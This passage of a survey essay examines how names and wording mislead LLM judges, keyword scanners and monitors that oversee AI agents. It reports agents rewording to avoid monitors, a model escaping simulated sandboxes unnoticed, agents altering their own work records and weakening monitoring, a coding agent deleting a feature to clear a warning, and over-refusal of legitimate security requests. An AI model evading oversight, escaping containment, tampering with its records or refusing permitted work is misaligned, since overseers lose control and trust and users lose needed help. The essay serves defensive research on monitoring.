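Names mattered far less when nearby code made the answer plain. Three models had to identify a variable's type, such as number or text, from such code. Renaming the variable changed their accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. This suggests that a judge should be least vulnerable to misleading names when the danger is visible in a few lines, and most vulnerable when it has to work out what a large piece of code is for.

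Telling the models that names might have been changed helped only partly. Shen and colleagues tried showing them examples of altered programs and asking them to replace all names with placeholders before answering. Several scores improved, but a difference always remained between scores with the original names and scores with misleading ones.

### Newer models

The models in the main Face/Off tests date from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current models. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested newer ones. They asked models to predict the output of small Python programs, then replaced the names in the programs with common ones from other projects. They also tried changing only the programs' inputs, or only the instructions to the model. The table shows the share of correct predictions. The last two rows cover a slightly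 different set of programs, on which the models' original scores were almost the same.

| What changed | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Names | 93.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |
| Inputs | 96.6% | 79.6% | 99.4% |
| Instructions | 97.1% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

GPT-5.2 scored 23 points lower with new names, but it did about as badly when the names stayed the same and something else changed, so its original score of 99.2% seems to have been unusually high. GPT-5 Nano is a better test, because new inputs and instructions hardly affected it, while new names lowered its score by about three points. Gemini 3 Pro's drop of less than one point was not statistically significant. Names therefore had little effect on these last two models, and their effect on GPT-5.2 is unclear. But the replacement names were irrelevant rather than deliberately misleading,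 so this test was easier than the hardest version of Face/Off.

Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, tested how Claude Opus 4.6 handles wrong names in code. The model corrected them in readable code, but when it reconstructed obfuscated code, it often kept wrong names recovered from the file. In 15 of 17 runs on one program, it kept at least one wrong name even though its comments correctly described what the code did. Instructions to check the names made no difference, but asking for a fresh implementation removed most of the wrong ones.

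The model may have understood the code even when it kept a recovered name, since its task was to restore the code and the name was really there. Its correct comments suggest that it often did. But the name could still mislead somebody who skimmed the restored code, or a scanner that searched it for words. The study covers only two programs, and Guzmán Lorenzo judged the comments alone, knowing which names were wrong.

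Two studies are closer to security work. *Beyond True or False* (2026) scored models on how well they explained vulnerabilities in code. Changing the code without altering its meaning lowered the score by 26.7%, or by 14.5% when the instructions offered guidance on the type of flaw. These figures cover surface changes in general, so they don't isolate the effect of names. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which an LLM judge missed an error in an explanation of a vulnerability because an outdated comment misled it. As a remedy, the paper proposes having the model record its reasoning in a fixed format, so that an ordinary program can check each step against the code. For example, the model would record where the program frees a piece of memory and where it uses that memory again.

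Apparently nobody has published a test of whether renaming changes the security verdicts of the newest models. The results so far suggest that stronger models are harder to mislead when they can read the code easily, but these results come from different tasks and only a few models.

### Refusing harmless requests over alarming words

Language models can also react to words by refusing to help. Developers train them to decline dangerous requests, and they sometimes decline harmless ones that sound similar. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that an early test called XSTest identified oversensitivity to particular words as a main cause. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) still found models refusing harmless requests because of a single word, and found that wording also affects refusals of harmful requests.

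This can hinder people who defend computer systems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend networks against professional attackers. Models from 2024, whose refusal rates may be quite different from current ones, refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words like "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. But the words alone predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole request predicted them well. The models were probably responding to how much the whole request, including its alarming words, resembled an attack.

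In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test that uses prompts about biological research, refusal rates ranged from under 1% for Llama 3.3 70B to about 95% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that the researchers had written as legitimate requests. The test doesn't show whether particular words caused the refusals.

Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. Refusals of malicious and harmless requests don't always increase together. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models and still helps with harmless security work.

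## What follows for the automated oversight of AI agents

A skill scanner assesses software before an agent uses it. A *monitor* watches the agent while it works, and may examine the commands it runs, the text it produces or the reasoning it writes down. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, it is now typical for one advanced AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning. Lexical rules can do part of this work faster and with less computation, but an agent's wording can cause them to err as easily as a skill's can.

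### Lists of commands

An operator can give an agent a list of forbidden commands or a list of allowed commands, which blocks everything not on it. Suppose the operator forbids `rm`, a command that deletes files, and the agent tries `rm old_draft.txt`. The match shows that the agent tried to run `rm`, but not whether the user wanted the draft deleted or whether anyone would miss it. The same rule would stop an agent from deleting a company's accounts with `rm`, and the two alerts would look much alike. If nothing matches, the operator learns even less, because `rm` is only one of many programs that can delete a file.

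A list of allowed commands is stronger. A command's name identifies a program, much as a package's name identifies a package, so an agent can't run an unlisted program by describing its request differently. But allowing one command can permit many actions. `python3` runs whatever Python program the agent gives it, so an operator who allows it has allowed nearly everything the agent's account can do.

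### Permissions that a task doesn't need

Other rules compare an agent's permissions with its task before the agent starts. For example, an agent that summarises the news shouldn't be able to send money. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well keyword rules find such excess permissions in 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. Each configuration has a task or role and a list of capabilities. According to the labels, 43% of the capabilities were unnecessary for the tasks.

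| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every capability | 43.0% | 100% | 0.601 |
| Five keyword rules combined | 51.1% | 91.0% | 0.654 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.4% | 83.9% | 0.695 |

The rules did only a little better than flagging everything. Their precision and recall imply that they flagged about 66% of the capabilities the tasks needed. A language model did somewhat better but still flagged roughly 43%.

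The rules used the declared capabilities and selected words in the task description. A match therefore shows that a permission looks risky or seems to have no counterpart in the description, but not that the agent could do without it. If the task is "keep my inbox tidy", a rule may not link it to a permission called `delete_message`, and may flag something the agent needs. This can happen with any task described in words the rule doesn't cover.

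Narrower rules made fewer mistakes but found almost nothing. The rule for privilege escalation (access to powers beyond an ordinary user's) was right 81% of the time but found 1% of the excess capabilities.

The overall scores also overstate how well every method works. In one of the six sources, the capability that the task needed always came first in the list, so a rule that kept the first capability and flagged the rest made no mistakes there, even though it ignored the text. Two sources did better when Zhao and colleagues checked for such flaws. They contain configurations for CrewAI and n8n, which are tools for building agents and automated workflows. The model had a higher F1 than the combined rules on the CrewAI source (0.518 against 0.448) but a lower one on the n8n source (0.362 against 0.411). Language models had labeled both sources and often disagreed with each other, so it isn't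 clear that either method is better.

Better labels would be hard to get, because what an agent needs is uncertain. For another source, the researchers counted a capability as excess if the agent hadn't used it in one recorded run. They acknowledge that this is only a rough substitute, since an agent may later need a capability it didn't use in that run.

### Tool descriptions and what the tools did

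A scanner that reads tool descriptions can also be misled because a tool may not do what its description says. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured how much this matters. They ran an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4,047 sessions, each in its own container. For each session they kept the tool descriptions the agent received, the transcript of its work, and a record of *system calls*, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system's core, the kernel, when it opens a file, starts another program or sends data.

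In about half the sessions, the agent used tools from 31 real third-party servers, for which the researchers had written harmful alterations. The table compares four detectors on 1,871 of these sessions, including 731 in which an attack took effect.

| Detector | Evidence | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's tool scanner, rules only | Tool descriptions | 15.9% | 16.3% |
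| Qwen3 80B, shown 14 examples | All three records | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method | All three records | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | System calls | 98.1% | 2.6% |

An alert from the text-only scanner was almost no evidence of an attack. The main reason is that 52 of the 82 harmful alterations changed what a server did without changing its descriptions, so no rule about descriptions could have detected them. Other alterations put coercive instructions into the descriptions, but in words that the scanner's patterns didn't cover. The other half of the sessions had no third-party server, so the scanner had nothing to read. The attacks in those sessions arrived through files, web pages or the user's own request.

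The comparison puts the scanner at an unfair disadvantage. The researchers ran it without its optional language model. They also counted every alert as false if no attack took effect in that session, even if they had tampered with the tool and the agent hadn't triggered the attack. Some of those alerts may have been right about the tool's description. XGBoost and Llama also had the advantage of being trained on other sessions from the same collection.

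King and colleagues also tested the detectors on families of attack that were absent from the training data. They measured the chance that a detector gives a random attack session a higher score than a random session without an attack, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Llama scored 0.922 and XGBoost 0.850, which suggests that they had learned more than the particular attacks in the collection. But if one session in a hundred contained an attack, only about 28% of Llama's alerts would be correct, even at the 98.1% detection rate and 2.6% false-alarm rate in the table.

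One clear advantage of the text scanner is that it can run before the agent starts. The other detectors checked finished sessions, and by then a password may already have been stolen.

Oversight also needs sensible rules for interpreting the behaviour it records. Falco, a widely used open-source tool, applies fixed rules to system calls. With its default rules, it flagged every session, harmful or not. Those rules were written for servers, where programs rarely open a command line, read the system's list of users or create a hidden file. The software that ran the agent did these things in nearly every session. Falco's alerts were accurate but useless for finding attacks, as were the skill scanners' alerts about ordinary uses of access keys.

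Names mattered even in the system calls. The Llama detector's input included the network addresses a session contacted and the names of its temporary files. When the researchers replaced most of these with placeholders and retrained the detector, its score on unfamiliar attacks fell from 0.922 to 0.759. Some of that loss is reasonable, since the destination often distinguishes theft from an ordinary login.

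XGBoost used only counts and similar numbers, such as how many files a session opened, so renaming would not affect it. But a count can be as superficial as a name. TabPFN, another detector that used the same numbers, scored only 0.662 on a different agent. Its predictions depended heavily on the number of temporary files, which Claude's software always creates and the other agent's software often does not.

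Different attacks also leave evidence in different records. When a tool secretly copied passwords into a log, detectors that saw only the descriptions and transcripts averaged 0.586, little better than guessing, while those that saw system calls averaged 0.976. When a planted document steered what the agent wrote, the transcripts were better evidence, averaging 0.906 against 0.703 for system calls. An overseer who kept only one kind of record would therefore be more likely to miss one of these attacks.

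### Words in outputs and reasoning

Searching an agent's reasoning for particular words has the same problems as searching a skill for them. If a rule looks for "bypass" and the agent writes that it could bypass the approval step, the match shows that the idea came up, but not whether the agent acted on it. If the word never appears, the agent may have had no such plan, or it may have carried one out without writing it down.

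Searching an agent's outputs can be more informative, because sometimes the text itself is the harm. If a message to a stranger contains an access key in a recognisable format, it is very likely leaking the key, and the operator can stop the message without knowing why the agent wrote it. Most harmful outputs have no such format, and the operator cannot tell what they mean from a matching word.

### From software authors to agents

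The argument that name-based scanning rewards renaming rests on four premises: the scanner responds to wording, authors can change the wording without changing anything else, being flagged is bad for them, and they can learn what triggers a flag. For AI agents, whether the first premise holds depends on the monitor, since a detector that counts system calls is unaffected by wording.

Rewording is even easier for an agent than for an author. An author who renames a skill may lose a name that users know, but an agent writes new text at every step anyway. Actions are harder to change than words, because an agent that has to delete a file must use something that deletes files. Reasoning can also be hard to change if the model needs to write it out to solve the problem.

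Agents differ most from authors on the third premise. An agent has no sales or reputation to protect. If a monitor only alerts a person, the agent loses nothing and may never find out. A flag affects the agent in two situations. If the monitor blocks a command, the agent may try another command or another wording, as it would after any other error. If developers count flags against a model during training, training will favour whatever wording avoids the penalty, whether or not the behaviour changes. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that penalising what a monitor reads can hide the signal without removing the behaviour.

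Neither situation requires intent to deceive. The coding agents that cleared a warning by deleting a new feature may just have chosen the quickest way to get a clean result.

An agent can learn what triggers a flag from the error message it usually gets as soon as a command fails. It may forget the lesson when the task ends, but training combines the lessons of many attempts. An agent can also react to a monitor without knowing its rules. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says OpenAI found that agents wrote markedly less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching. It also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

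If all four premises hold, flagged wording should become rarer without the agent becoming safer. Sometimes, though, a rule might improve the agent's behavior. For example, an agent that is not allowed to delete a file might move it to a folder from which the user can recover it. Where the argument does hold, it may apply more fully to agents than to skill authors. Skill authors decide separately whether to reword, and a scanner becomes more useful if mainly the honest ones do. Copies of a model, however, share their training, so if training teaches the model to avoid a word, they will probably avoid it in harmless and harmful tasks alike. The rule will then catch less, and its remaining alerts will be no more reliable.

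However, an agent's overseer can control the environment in which it runs, which a skill catalogue can't do. ClawHub can refuse to list a skill, but it doesn't control the computer on which somebody installs it. An agent's operator can decide which files it may open, which accounts it may use and whether it can reach the internet. If the agent has no network connection, it can't send a password to a stranger by rewording the attempt.

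AISI used this power after some of its own agents, which had internet access for a cybersecurity test, took sustained action against real people outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk tests. Before resuming, it tightened internet access, began monitoring the tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. The case also shows why operators don't remove every permission. AISI had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it, and the test would have been less realistic without it.

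### How far written reasoning can be relied on

Many models reason in words before they answer, and researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. It can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described monitoring this text as a promising but imperfect way to oversee AI. They thought the ability to do so might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

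A monitor can rely on a chain of thought only if the model has to write its reasoning down and doesn't choose what to leave out. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI studied a measure related to each condition. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, which improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text and with some changes in its design. The second is how well a model can control what its reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase this control, and so can training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

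Drawing on AISI's tests of new models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. That test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models leave things out unprompted.

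In another test, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed-off environments that limit what an agent can reach. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

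Other evidence suggests that agents' reasoning remains useful for oversight. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to alter the records of their own work and weaken the monitoring of its internal systems, but their reasoning was transparent when they did so. METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in tampering with its reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring worthwhile, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

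A warning sign in an agent's reasoning is worth investigating, but its absence is becoming weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. This problem is worse for a word search than for a monitor that follows the whole argument, because avoiding a few words is presumably easier than keeping an entire subject out of a long chain of thought.

### Where simple rules still belong

Speed makes the case for simple rules stronger for agents than for skills. King and colleagues recorded about 3,500 system calls in an average session. A fixed rule can check each call as it happens and stop a harmful one. A language model that took one second per call would add nearly an hour to the session.

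Rules are also more consistent than models. Zhao and colleagues asked models to find the step at which a failed run had gone wrong, using 126 runs labelled by people. When they repeated the test under the same conditions, Claude Opus 5 named a different step in 9 of the runs and GPT-6 Astra in 6. Both models picked the right step only about half the time. A fixed rule may be wrong as often, but it will make the same error each time it is given the same input. After an accident, an investigator can establish which rule fired, or why none did.

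An agent cannot change the result of a rule by explaining its actions. A language model acting as a monitor, however, reads text written by the agent it is judging, and a plausible explanation may lead it to dismiss a real danger.

These strengths matter most when the name alone is enough to decide the case, as with a list of allowed programs, a list of permitted network addresses or a search for keys in a known format. An operator has good reason to let such rules block an action outright. A word in free text is much weaker evidence, so rules that match one are better used for triage, where a match decides what a person or a language model should read next, as in the hybrid skill scanners. The operator should also have some unmatched sessions reviewed at random, because otherwise nobody will notice if agents have stopped using the words on the list.

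Whoever reads the flagged session needs a precise question, such as "Did the agent delete anything that the user hadn't asked it to delete?" The reader can answer it by comparing the user's request with the record of deleted files, and a second reader can check the answer. A vague question like "Is this suspicious?" can lead the reader to react to alarming words instead. Precise questions helped GPT-5.4 tell safeguards from risks in skills, and there is no obvious reason they would help less with agents, though none of these studies tested this.

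Developers can also keep some detectors out of training. Suppose a company penalises a model whenever one monitor flags it, and a second monitor, not used in training, checks the same sessions. If alerts from both become rarer, the behaviour has probably improved, but if only the first monitor's alerts do, the model may have learned to change its wording. This test works only if the company also keeps the second monitor out of its release decisions. If it trains several versions of a model and always releases the one with the fewest alerts from the second monitor, it is selecting for models that avoid triggering that monitor, even if it never penalises those alerts in training.
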